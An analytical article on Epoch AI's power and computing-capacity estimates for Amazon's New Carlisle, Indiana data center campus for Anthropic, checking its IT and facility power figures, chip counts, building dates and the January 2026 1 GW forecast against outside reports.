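# Epoch AI's Power Projection for Amazon's Project Rainier Campus in Indiana

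## The campus and what Amazon has announced

Amazon is building the New Carlisle data center campus on about 1,200 acres of former farmland in St. Joseph County, Indiana, 15 miles west of South Bend. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, runs it. The campus is the largest known part of Project Rainier, Amazon's program of computing clusters for Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In November 2025 the research institute Epoch AI forecast that the campus would pass 1 gigawatt (GW) of power capacity in January 2026, before any other site on its list. Epoch bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and revises them as construction continues.

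Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch believes they are Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designed for AI. Weise and Metz reported in *At Amazon's biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI* (The New York Times, June 2025) that Anthropic rents the chips and that the site was built with Anthropic as its only customer. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, told them that having so much computing in one place would let the company train a single AI system on all of it. Trainium2 is less powerful than Nvidia's best chips, and Amazon compensates by packing about twice as many into each building. The smaller chips are also easier to cool. Amazon blows outside air through the buildings and adds municipal water in hot months.

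Epoch's data centers hub is a public database of large AI data centers, with estimates of each site's power, computing capacity and cost over time. Epoch launched it on 4 November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, and published the 1 GW forecast the same day in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The hub has since added sites abroad. Epoch estimates that it now covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%. Epoch counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are within 10 km of each other, so the whole New Carlisle campus is a single entry. Epoch ranks the campus second in the world by the power of its computing equipment, behind Colossus 2 in Memphis.

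### What a gigawatt measures

Epoch uses two measures of a site's power. IT power is the capacity of the computing equipment alone: the servers with their chips, memory and networking. Facility power is the capacity of the entire site, including cooling, lighting and the electricity lost in power supplies. The ratio between them is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

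The PUE that companies publish is an average based on energy used over some period. Peak PUE compares capacities and tends to be a little higher because cooling needs the most power on the hottest days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets peak PUE at 1.2 for Amazon and Google and 1.4 for most other operators, unless there is evidence for a different value.

At a peak PUE of 1.2, a campus that can draw 1 GW in total has about 833 megawatts (MW) for its computers, and a campus with 1 GW of computers needs 1.2 GW in total. A growing site therefore reaches 1 GW of facility power before it reaches 1 GW of IT power, perhaps by many months. This matters because Epoch's November 2025 forecast was in facility power, while its current page on the campus gives IT power. Both measures describe what the site could draw with everything running, and the electricity it uses on a given day may be well below that.

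Epoch measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a site's theoretical peak speed. It divides the combined peak speed of all the site's AI chips, in 8-bit operations per second, by that of one H100, about 1.98 × 10^15. Epoch counts the nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in the first seven buildings as 300,000 H100e, so one Trainium2 counts as a little over 0.6 of an H100. Amazon's chip counts therefore can't be compared directly with Epoch's H100e counts, and the conversion changes with newer Trainium generations.

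### The $11 billion plan

Amazon began talking to utilities about a site for AI a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP) suggested the land near New Carlisle, and Amazon owned it by early 2024. On 25 April 2024, Indiana's governor, Eric Holcomb, announced that AWS planned to invest $11 billion in a data center campus there and create at least 1,000 jobs. In *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (2024), the state's economic development agency, IEDC, called it the largest capital investment announcement in Indiana's history. Carl Baxmeyer, president of the county's board of commissioners, spoke of construction "over the next decade" in News From The States' *Amazon Web Services to build $11B Indiana data center campus*.

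The $11 billion covers only part of the campus Amazon now plans. Weise and Metz reported that in its tax deal Amazon promised that sum for 16 buildings, and that by June 2025 it intended to build almost twice as many. The figure probably also excludes the chips. Epoch estimates the capital cost of the first 16 buildings at $34.5 billion, including computing hardware. Its cost model assigns $12 billion of every $38 billion to land, buildings and utility works, and that share of $34.5 billion is $10.9 billion. The match may be a coincidence, since Epoch applies the same cost per watt to every data center, but any such estimate would be hard to reconcile with $11 billion paying for both the 16 buildings and their AI chips.

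### Project Rainier

Amazon named the program Project Rainier in December 2024 at its re:Invent conference, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. The name referred to more than one place from the start. Lockwood's notes on the project, which draw on Amazon's own description, describe a single system of "hundreds of thousands" of accelerators spread "across the U.S.", with New Carlisle as the most public installation. Weise and Metz added Mississippi as a second location, and North Carolina and Pennsylvania as possible ones. In October 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the project was in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi.

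A figure for Project Rainier is therefore not automatically a figure for Indiana.

### Where the 2.2 gigawatts come from

The largest reported power figure for the campus, 2.2 GW, comes from the June 2025 New York Times article, which also gave the plan for around 30 buildings. Seven were standing at the time, and bulldozers were preparing the ground for an eighth. Amazon had not decided on the final number of buildings, which depended partly on whether it could get permission to build on a 10-acre wetland in the middle of the site.

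Weise and Metz wrote that the facility "will consume 2.2 gigawatts of electricity" but gave no source for the number, which may have come from Amazon, the utility or a public filing. Four months later, Amazon's announcement that the cluster was running gave no power capacity for the site. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) repeated the 2.2 GW figure that November. The $11 billion in its headline is the budget for 16 buildings, while 2.2 GW is the power demand of about 30.

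Two pieces of evidence suggest that the 2.2 GW figure describes load on the grid. The first is in the same newspaper report. AEP had told regulators that its peak load in Indiana would rise from about 2.8 GW in 2024 to more than 7 GW by around 2030, and Weise and Metz wrote that Amazon's campus made up about half of that growth. Half would be about 2.1 GW. The second is in PJM's *TEAC* (2024), a set of slides that AEP presented to the regional grid operator in October 2024. A customer had asked for 1,100 MW in the New Carlisle area, with initial service by 15 December 2026, and AEP proposed two new 345-kilovolt stations to supply it. AEP did not name the customer in the slides, but called the work "Project Amazing Sites 100 and 201". The request is half of 2.2 GW, which would make sense if it covered the original 16 buildings and Amazon then roughly doubled its plan.

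A utility counts everything its customer draws, chillers and lights included. If 2.2 GW is a utility's number, it is facility power, and at Epoch's ratio of 1.2 it would leave about 1.83 GW for the computers. The alternative reading, 2.2 GW of IT power, implies a site drawing 2.64 GW, well over half of AEP's expected growth. Facility power is the better reading, then, but it remains an inference. The newspaper's "about half" could itself have been worked out from the 2.2 GW, in which case it confirms nothing. (The comparison with a million homes is no help either. Epoch gets a million homes out of a single gigawatt.)

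### Half a million chips, and a million

On 29 October 2025, Amazon announced that Project Rainier was "fully operational" with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. It expected Claude to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Press coverage often merged the two numbers, but the first is for Project Rainier and the second is for all Trainium2 chips running Claude.

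Amazon's announcement gives half a million chips as the size of the whole Rainier cluster, "spread across multiple data centers in the United States". It describes St. Joseph County as "one of the Project Rainier sites", which suggests that Indiana has fewer than half a million. But AWS chief executive Matt Garman said in an interview quoted by Epoch that there were "about 500,000 [Trainium2] chips in Indiana today". Both statements can be true only if nearly all of the chips Amazon counted as Rainier were at New Carlisle, in the seven buildings then running. "Fully operational" must also refer only to that first cluster, because about three quarters of the planned buildings were not yet running or not yet built.

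Amazon's figure of one million chips covers chips for Claude, for both training and inference (running a finished model for users), and Amazon did not tie it to a particular site. Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025) similarly described Anthropic using more than a million chips in a cluster spread over several US data centers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was less clear on an earnings call a day later, when he spoke of "a cluster that has 500,000 plus chips going to 1 million" (quoted in PPC Land). SiliconANGLE (2025) applied the figure to the Indiana campus alone, reporting that its seven buildings held nearly 500,000 chips and that this number was expected to exceed a million by the end of the year.

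Nothing in Amazon's announcement supports the claim that the Indiana campus alone reached a million chips, which would have required it to double its chips in two months. Epoch AI estimates that five buildings at Amazon's Mississippi site had also been operating since June 2025, with a total capacity of 214,000 H100e. If those buildings also use Trainium2 chips (Epoch's ratio of computing capacity to power is the same at both sites), Mississippi held around 350,000 of them. Together with the half million at New Carlisle, that would make about 850,000, so Amazon could have reached a million with a modest addition in Indiana or none at all.

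### The other Indiana sites

On 24 November 2025 Amazon announced a further $15 billion investment in northern Indiana and 2.4 GW of data center capacity. This project is separate from the New Carlisle campus. Amazon called the investment "additional to" the $11 billion in St. Joseph County and said it would go to new sites. It is easy to mistake for an expansion of New Carlisle because it is in the same region, the announcement mentions Project Rainier, and its capacity is close to the 2.2 GW figure for New Carlisle.

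AEP's subsidiary Indiana Michigan Power serves the New Carlisle area, and AWS was a party to the settlement on terms for very large customers that AEP (2025) announced in February. The new sites will instead buy electricity from NIPSCO, the utility for much of northern Indiana. Utility Dive reported that NIPSCO's deliveries start in 2027 and climb to as much as 2.4 GW by the end of 2032. Amazon has a one-time option, open until 31 March 2029, to cut that total by half, or 1.2 GW. The 2.4 GW is a ceiling on what the utility will supply, so it measures facility power.

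One of the new sites is at Wheatfield in Jasper County, where Amazon broke ground on 12 November 2026. Inside INdiana Business' *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus* (2026) puts the site at 304 acres, a quarter of New Carlisle's size. *Amazon starts its $7B Indiana campus; the gas plant comes in 2030* (Sean, 2026) lists New Carlisle, Hobart and Wheatfield as three campuses with a combined investment of about $33 billion, which matches the sum of the $11 billion, the $15 billion and Wheatfield's $7 billion. The gas plant in the title is part of the NIPSCO contract, and its delay to 2030 does not directly affect New Carlisle.

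### The 2026 agreement with Anthropic

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Amazon under which it will spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years and secure up to 5 GW of capacity for training and running Claude. Nearly 1 GW of that, from a mix of Trainium2 and the newer Trainium3 chips, was to come online by the end of 2026. Anthropic also said it was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips, but again did not say where.

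Neither company tied the capacity to New Carlisle. In its own announcement, Amazon cited Project Rainier and its nearly half a million chips as an existing achievement and did not name Indiana. The agreement includes inference in Asia and Europe, so some of the capacity will be outside the United States. The companies also did not say whether the capacity refers to IT power or facility power.

Epoch estimates the campus's 2026 additions at about 410 MW of IT power, or about 490 MW of facility power. In a rough comparison, either figure is less than half of the nearly 1 GW Anthropic was promised for that year, and part of the added capacity was already running when the companies signed. If Epoch's estimate is about right and the companies kept to their schedule, most of the promised capacity went to other sites.

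## How Epoch turns buildings into megawatts

Epoch usually works out a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so a building can hold only as much computing as its cooling can handle. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a model built on the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

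IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove. The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. But it can also produce large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building.

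The standard AWS buildings at New Carlisle have no obvious outside fans to count, and Epoch treats them as beyond the scope of its cooling model. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) described their design as optimized for air cooling and identical to that of AWS's ordinary cloud data centers of five years earlier. Satellite images therefore show how many buildings there are and how finished they look, but little about how much power each one can use.

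### One building, many times over

Epoch estimates the power of one building and multiplies by the number of buildings. It gives 398 MW of IT power for the first seven buildings, 626 MW for the first 11 and 910 MW for the first 16, or about 57 MW per building in each case. Its Mississippi figures also come to about 57 MW per building. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* gives 228 MW for four buildings, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* gives 284 MW for the five buildings now running.

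Using the same estimate for every building is reasonable because Amazon builds the same design repeatedly. Epoch found the Madison site by looking for buildings like the ones in Indiana. But errors in that estimate don't average out across the campus. If 57 MW is 10% too low per building, the total for all 16 is also 10% too low.

The 57 MW most likely comes from backup generators. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of Public Meeting* (2024) shows that the state had a draft permit for the campus by October 2024. Epoch's sources for the site include a permit application for the northern part of the campus and the generator model named in it. Companies often install enough backup capacity to run the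 whole site at its peak. When they do, the generators' combined capacity is a fair estimate of facility power.

That assumption can fail in both directions. Epoch warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Spare generators would push backup capacity above peak power. Amazon told the local television station ABC57 that it had applied for permits for 911 generators across two New Carlisle campuses (*Backup diesel generators at AWS Data Center Campuses in New Carlisle*). If those campuses are the two halves of the site that Epoch tracks as one, each generator would need to supply about 2.5 MW to match the facility power that Epoch projects for all 32 buildings, which is plausible for a large diesel generator.

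### Half a million chips as a check

When the number of chips is known, Epoch prefers a different formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers network switches and other equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI calculates that server power per chip, which includes the chip and its share of the server's processors, memory and networking, is 1.53 times the power of the chip alone. Multiplied together, the two factors come to 1.74. Both come from designs for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Epoch uses the combined factor for Trainium too, although Amazon's servers may have quite different overheads.

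The first seven buildings have 398 MW of IT power and nearly 500,000 chips, or about 0.8 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Dividing by 1.14, the ratio of IT power to server power, gives 0.7 kW of server power per chip.

Epoch's model uses slightly more power per chip. Globaia (2026), which republished Epoch's dataset without rounding, lists 1,044,980 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle. That count fits the first 16 buildings, and dividing 910 MW by it gives 0.87 kW per chip. Dividing again by 1.74 gives 500 watts for the chip alone, which is probably the value Epoch entered because it is such a round number.

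At 0.87 kW per chip, Epoch's estimate of 398 MW for the first seven buildings would power about 457,000 chips. Epoch therefore seems to have started with the power, derived the chips from it, and accepted Garman's "about 500,000" as confirmation. Half a million chips would need 435 MW, 9% more than Epoch's estimate, which works out to 62 MW per building and 995 MW for 16 buildings. The two methods agree fairly well, given that one relies on diesel generators and the other on a remark in an interview. Since Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* calls the chip method the more reliable of Epoch's two usual ones, the 398 MW may be a little low.

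There is no such confirmation for the other buildings, and the supply of chips gives some reason for caution. In March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's total Trainium2 production from about 2.5 million chips to about 1.4 million when it stopped inferring the total from Project Rainier's data centers and switched to figures Amazon had disclosed. Sixteen full buildings in Indiana and five in Madison would hold about 1.37 million chips, nearly the entire supply. Either Amazon had made more chips than Epoch thought, or some buildings had power but not yet a full set of chips. Epoch is less confident in its Trainium volumes than in those for any other chip, so the first explanation is quite possible. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also expected "just under a million" chips in Amazon's largest campus.

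### From IT power to facility power

Epoch appears to use its default peak PUE of 1.2 at New Carlisle. It projects 1,925 MW of IT power for the full campus. Multiplying that by 1.2 gives 2,310 MW, close to the 2.3 GW of facility power that a cited permit suggests. Ullah's summary of Epoch's data for July 2025 also fits, since it puts the site at 478 MW, which is 398 × 1.2.

| Buildings | IT power (MW) | IT power per building (MW) | Facility power at 1.2 (MW) | H100e per MW of IT power |
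|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 398 | 57 | 478 | 754 |
| 1–16 | 910 | 57 | 1,092 | 754 |
| 17–18 | 127 | 64 | 152 | 1,043 |
| 1–18 | 1,037 | 58 | 1,244 | 789 |

On these numbers, the campus passes 1 GW of facility power with its 15th building and 1 GW of IT power with buildings 17 and 18.

A PUE of 1.2 could be too high for a campus that cools its buildings mostly with outside air, since fans use much less power than chillers. Google, which has the same default, averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, although an average is normally lower than a peak. With 910 MW of IT power, 16 buildings would still exceed 1 GW at any PUE above 1.10. If Epoch did start from generator capacity, a lower PUE would raise its estimate for the computers and leave the total unchanged. A PUE of 1.10 could explain the whole discrepancy with the chip count, since that is the ratio of 478 MW of facility power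 to 435 MW for chips and servers.

These figures are all capacities. Epoch expects the data centers it tracks to use 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. For the 18 buildings, that would be roughly 750 to 1,000 MW.

### Outside estimates and the margin of error

Weise and Metz's 2.2 GW for around 30 buildings is about 73 MW each. The 2.2 GW is probably facility power, so the 73 MW should be compared with Epoch's facility power per building rather than its 57 MW figure. Epoch's facility power is 68 MW for each of the first 16 buildings and higher for later ones, with an average of 72 MW over the full campus.

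Cleanview's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an October 2025 article by the founder of a company that tracks data center projects, put the first seven buildings at about 525 MW, or 75 MW each. The article doesn't explain how it got this figure, which it describes as what the buildings "are consuming". If the figure means facility power, it is 10% above Epoch's 478 MW and almost exactly what half a million chips would need at 0.87 kW each and a PUE of 1.2. It may come from that calculation, or from rounding up the buildings' share of the 2.2 GW, so it is weak evidence that Epoch's estimate is too low. If Cleanview meant IT power, the gap grows to 32%.

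*Amazon's AI Resurgence*, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis, is a better comparison because it specifies IT capacity. It gives a total of more than 1.3 GW for three AWS campuses then nearing completion for Anthropic. If those are New Carlisle and the two in Mississippi, Epoch's figures for the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle and the first five and four at the Mississippi campuses add up to 1.42 GW.

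Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the current estimate of 1,037 MW, that gives a range of 741 to 1,452 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, the range for facility power is 889 to 1,742 MW.

A campus estimated at 1,037 MW could therefore easily be below 1 GW. If the errors are log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a factor of 1.4 as too low by the same factor, 18 working buildings have about a 55% chance of exceeding 1 GW of IT power and about an 80% chance of exceeding 1 GW of facility power.

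However, the factor of 1.4 describes Epoch's estimates in general, and Epoch gives it alongside tests of the cooling model, which Epoch can't use here. In those tests, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. The range implied by the factor of 1.4 is probably too wide for buildings 1–7, since an error of 40% would be hard to reconcile with half a million chips. For the other 11 buildings, that range also has to cover the possibility that Amazon changed the design or the equipment.

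### From power to computing capacity

Tom's Hardware lists Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one chip equals 0.656 H100e. Multiplying by the 1,044,980 chips gives 686,000 H100e, Epoch's figure for the first 16 buildings.

Buildings 17 and 18 add 127 MW and about 132,500 H100e, or 1,043 H100e per megawatt, which is 38% more than the earlier buildings. Epoch uses nearly the same ratio for buildings 19–32, where it assumes the newer Trainium3. It evidently assumed Trainium3 for buildings 17 and 18 too, even though its summary of the site mentions only Trainium2. The dataset's count of 1,044,980 chips also includes only Trainium2, and those chips account for none of the computing capacity in buildings 17 and 18.

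AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists Trainium3's speed as 2,520 trillion operations per second, or about 1.27 H100e. At that speed, Buildings 17 and 18 would hold around 104,000 Trainium3 chips. If they contain Trainium2 instead, the campus has about 782,000 H100e rather than 818,000, a difference of less than 5%.

It is harder to establish whether Trainium3 delivers that much more per megawatt. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reported twice the performance of Trainium2 and 40% better energy efficiency, which is close to Epoch's 38%. But Epoch's ratio implies a chip of only about 700 watts. In Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip*, an AWS executive said before the launch that the next generation would need liquid cooling, and that chips need it above 1,000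 watts. With Epoch's overheads, a 1,000-watt Trainium3 would provide about 730 H100e per megawatt, slightly fewer than Trainium2. That would eliminate the efficiency gain Amazon had promised, so either the chip uses less than 1,000 watts or its servers have lower overheads than Nvidia's.

The newer buildings may have different cooling. In June 2026, Epoch noted generators and cooling equipment still under construction around buildings 17 and 18, whereas the earlier buildings have no obvious external units. If the new cooling equipment turns out to be chillers, Epoch could use its normal method there.

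### What the $39.3 billion covers

Epoch estimates the capital cost of the 18 buildings at $39.3 billion by multiplying the 1,037 MW by about $38 billion per GW of IT power, so any error in the power estimate produces a proportional error in the cost. About $27 billion of the total is for servers and networking, and the remaining $12 billion or so is for buildings, land and utility works.

Epoch's launch article in November 2025 used a higher rate, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by 1.14 converts that to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so the estimated costs barely changed.

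Epoch's uniform rate fits New Carlisle only roughly, because Amazon uses chips it designs itself and buildings without the usual chillers there. The true cost could be well below Epoch's figure. When a building starts running, Epoch counts the capital needed to fund it, which may differ from what the owner has paid by then.

The closest equivalent to Amazon's $11 billion in Epoch's model is the $12 billion for construction, which covers two more buildings than Amazon's promise did. Most of the difference between $11 billion and $39.3 billion is computing hardware, so comparing those two figures would wrongly suggest that the project had cost more than three times its budget.

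## How Epoch dates the buildings, and how the January 2026 forecast turned out

Amazon rarely announces when a particular building at New Carlisle starts running, so Epoch infers most of the dates, starting from the roof because it is easy to see from above. By default, Epoch assumes that a building becomes operational 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow time to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch waits for evidence of both before counting the building as operational.

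The rule depends on two kinds of image. Low-resolution satellite images are free and arrive about every three days, though clouds can spoil them. They show land clearing and roofs, but Epoch AI needs high-resolution images to tell whether a generator is finished. Those are sporadic, and Epoch lists only five for New Carlisle, the latest from 3 June 2026.

### From roofs to running buildings

Epoch adds buildings in groups, so its estimate of the campus's power rises in four jumps. Amazon presumably switched the buildings on more gradually.

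| Date | Buildings running | IT power (MW) | Facility power at 1.2 (MW) | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 | 478 | Rule, with a company statement in October 2025 |
| 23 December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 | 751 | Satellite image |
| 23 March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 | 1,092 | Estimate from the progress of earlier buildings |
| 19 October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 | 1,244 | Rule, plus four months |

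Only the first group has a company statement confirming that it was running. Epoch counts buildings 1–7 as running from 23 June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. Garman's remark in October about 500,000 chips confirms that they were running by then but doesn't give a start date. DataCenterNews reported that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months, which would mean April 2025. Epoch's date may therefore be a couple of months late. Epoch also gives 23 June as the starting date for five buildings in Mississippi. Two sites in different states probably didn't start on the same day, so the date may be when Epoch learned about them.

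Epoch dated buildings 8–11 from an image instead of using its default of 150 days after the roof is complete. The roof of building 11 was complete by 10 May 2025, so the default would have given 7 October. But an image from 26 September showed workers still installing generators, and Garman's chip count in October was only enough for seven buildings. Epoch waited for its next high-resolution image, from 23 December, in which the generators and roof chimneys looked finished, and used that date as the start date for all four buildings. That is 227 days after the roof date, and the buildings could have been running for weeks by then.

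The roof of building 16 was complete by 26 September, so the default would have put the third group at 23 February 2026 at the latest. On 9 February a few generators at buildings 12–16 still looked incomplete, and Epoch chose 23 March instead. Epoch says it based the date on how long earlier buildings took to finish from the state buildings 12–16 had reached in December. It most likely used buildings 8–11, which had unfinished generators in the 26 September image and appeared complete in the 23 December image. Those images are 88 days apart, and 23 March is 90 days after the second one. If that was the method, the March date depends partly on when clear satellite images were available.

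Epoch has no high-resolution image taken between 9 February and 3 June that could narrow this down. Its note on the June image covers only building 17 onwards.

### Buildings 17 and 18

The roofs of buildings 17 and 18 were almost complete on 23 December 2025. Epoch assumed that they needed one more month and then applied its rule:

- 23 December 2025 + 30 days for the roofs = 22 January 2026
- 22 January + 150 days = 21 June 2026
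- 21 June + 120 days for commissioning and unfinished cooling units = 19 October 2026

A table that Epoch AI made around June 2026 shows the campus growing on 21 June, so Epoch added the last 120 days after that. Globaia (2026) copied Epoch's dataset on 4 September, and the copy already included the entry for 19 October, with the same explanation. On 19 October, the campus's IT power in the dataset rose from 910 to 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log that a program generates from the dataset, listed the increase as "buildout progress". But Epoch had calculated the increase weeks earlier, and its latest high-resolution image was four and a half months old.

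The calculation also starts too early. Epoch's image from 9 February showed roof work still under way at both buildings, 18 days after its assumed completion date for the roofs. Counting 270 days from 9 February gives 6 November at the earliest. The roofs were complete by 3 June, and counting from then gives 28 February 2027.

AWS has apparently given a later date. According to Baxtel's *Amazon*, an entry in a trade directory, AWS confirmed in November 2026 that seven completed buildings on the north campus were running and that the last two would follow in the first half of 2027. Epoch places buildings 17 and 18 in the north and buildings 8–16 farther south, so the north campus's nine buildings are almost certainly 1–7, 17 and 18.

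If so, Epoch counted the last two buildings at least ten weeks too early. Baxtel summarizes the statement without quoting it, so the summary may be inaccurate. But the statement is more recent than any of Epoch's images, and it fits the unfinished equipment in the latest image. The better estimate for early December 2026 is therefore 16 running buildings, with 910 MW of IT power and about 1,092 MW of facility power.

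### The January forecast

In its launch article of 4 November 2025, Epoch AI listed five data centers that would "likely cross the 1 GW mark of total facility power" in 2026. It expected New Carlisle to cross first, in January, followed by Colossus 2 in February. According to Epoch's later dating, New Carlisle had 751 MW throughout January and passed 1 GW on 23 March, about two months later than forecast.

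The article doesn't explain why Epoch expected January, but Epoch probably applied its default 150-day rule. Counting back 150 days from January 2026 gives a roof completion date between 4 August and 3 September 2025. Epoch knew from the image of 26 September that the roof of building 16 was complete, and it could have used low-resolution images to estimate when that happened. Epoch would then have expected the generators to be ready in time, which they weren't.

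The forecast was most likely too early. For 11 buildings to draw 1 GW, each would have to draw 91 MW, a third more than Epoch's estimate of 68 MW and well above any outside estimate. The main doubt is that Amazon could have started some of buildings 12–16 before finishing their generators, which are only needed when the grid fails. Epoch thought this unlikely.

The March date is less certain. Epoch's milestone is the earliest date on which it expects a site to have reached 1 GW, and its estimate for New Carlisle jumps from 751 to 1,092 MW in a single day. The campus needed only four of the five new buildings to reach 1 GW, and they may have started at different times. The margin is also thin, since 16 buildings would fall short of 1 GW if Epoch's figure per building were more than about 8% too high. However, the chip count suggests that the figure is too low. Baxtel also gives a PUE of 1.14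 for the first building, above the 1.10 that 16 buildings need to reach 1 GW.

Epoch correctly forecast that New Carlisle would beat Colossus 2. On 6 April 2026, Colossus 2 had about 560,000 H100e, about half of what Epoch later associated with 946 MW of IT power. That suggests it had roughly 480 MW of IT power at the time, or 670 MW of facility power at Epoch's usual facility-to-IT ratio of 1.4.

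New Carlisle's delay was also shorter than the one at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's Texas site. Epoch had expected Abilene to pass 1 GW in July, but in April 2026 it moved the expected start of the site's last two buildings from July to November, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running.

### The change from facility power to IT power

Epoch launched the hub with facility power as the headline figure for each site. Its changelog still gave facility figures for Abilene in April 2026, but by early September the dataset listed IT power.

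The change makes the January forecast look much worse than it was. Someone who checks it against the IT power on the current page will find 910 MW in March and 1,037 MW in October, and may conclude that the campus reached 1 GW nine months late. (If Baxtel is right about the last two buildings, the campus hasn't yet reached 1 GW of IT power.) The change can also look like a cut in Epoch's estimate, because the figure for the first seven buildings went from 478 MW to 398 MW, though the buildings didn't change.

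Epoch's articles don't always use the same measure as the hub. *OpenAI Stargate*, for example, gives every capacity as facility power, and converts a developer's 1.4 GW of IT power for one Texas site into about 2 GW. Comparing that 2 GW with New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would exaggerate the difference between the sites.

### Cleanview's date and the local reports

In *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, published in June 2026, Cleanview also dates the milestone to March 2026, citing its own satellite analysis. It reports that Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025. Both months match Epoch's timeline.

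How strong this agreement is as evidence depends on where Cleanview got its numbers, and some of them don't come from satellite images. Cleanview's database lists the first phase at 525 MW, and Cleanview puts the planned expansion at 1,725 MW. The first phase is exactly seven thirtieths of the combined 2,250 MW. Cleanview evidently took a total for 30 buildings and assigned the first seven their share, which also explains the 525 MW in its October 2025 article.

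For building 1 alone, however, Cleanview lists 69 MW, which is very close to Epoch's facility power per building. Reaching 1 GW takes 15 buildings at 69 MW each, or 14 at 75 MW. Either way, Cleanview's date implies that most of buildings 12–16 were running in March. The article doesn't describe the images or say which buildings they showed. Epoch's data is free to reuse and Cleanview may have drawn on it, so the match only modestly supports the March date.

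Local reporters got their first look inside the campus on 3 June 2026, according to ABC57's *AWS opens doors to $11 billion data center campus*. AWS opened a new administration building that day, and Epoch's latest image is from the same date. The hiring figure in Inside INdiana Business' *AWS graduates first New Carlisle workforce cohort, reports nearly 1,000 hires* is close to the 1,000 jobs Amazon promised with its original 16-building plan. That fits a campus with about 16 buildings running, but AWS could have hired people before their buildings were ready.

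ABC57's *Amazon details water and energy usage at New Carlisle data center* reported that AWS representatives told the county's water advisory board on 22 October that the site used about 35 to 40 gallons of water a minute. This figure can't be used to check the megawatts. Evaporating 40 gallons a minute removes only about 6 MW of heat, less than 1% of what a gigawatt campus produces at full load. Outside air must carry away nearly all the rest, and water use depends more on the weather than on the number of buildings.

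### The million-chip target

Amazon's target was a million Trainium2 chips for Claude by the end of 2025, when New Carlisle had 11 buildings running by Epoch's dating. Epoch's count of 1,044,980 chips for 16 buildings implies about 718,000 in the first 11, while Garman's figure of 500,000 for seven buildings implies about 786,000. On either estimate, the campus alone was at least 200,000 chips short of a million. It would have passed a million with the next five buildings, in March 2026.

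But the target also included chips outside Indiana. Adding the five buildings in Mississippi brings the total at the end of 2025 to 16 buildings, or about 1.04 million chips at Epoch's ratio if all were full of Trainium2. Amazon could have narrowly met its target that way.

This weakly supports Epoch's December date, since without buildings 8–11 Amazon would have needed at least 150,000 chips from other sites, though it may well have had them. Anthropic's own figure of a million chips is from April 2026, which is too late to test the date because Epoch had already counted buildings 12–16 by then.

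### New Carlisle's rank in December 2026

New Carlisle is second in Epoch AI's ranking by IT power. On 27 November it was first with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW, but by 30 November Epoch had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. Stargate Abilene was third in both versions, with 824 MW.

New Carlisle ranks third in computing capacity, with 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 (1,475,000) and Abilene (1,019,000) rank higher because their Nvidia chips deliver more computing per megawatt than Trainium2.

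These rankings count buildings 17 and 18. With only 16 buildings, New Carlisle would still be second by IT power, at 910 MW, but it would fall behind Abilene in facility power. Abilene's eight buildings total 1,176 MW, based on the figure of 147 MW per building that Epoch AI considers most trustworthy. New Carlisle's computing capacity would drop to 686,000 H100e, putting it fifth, behind Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

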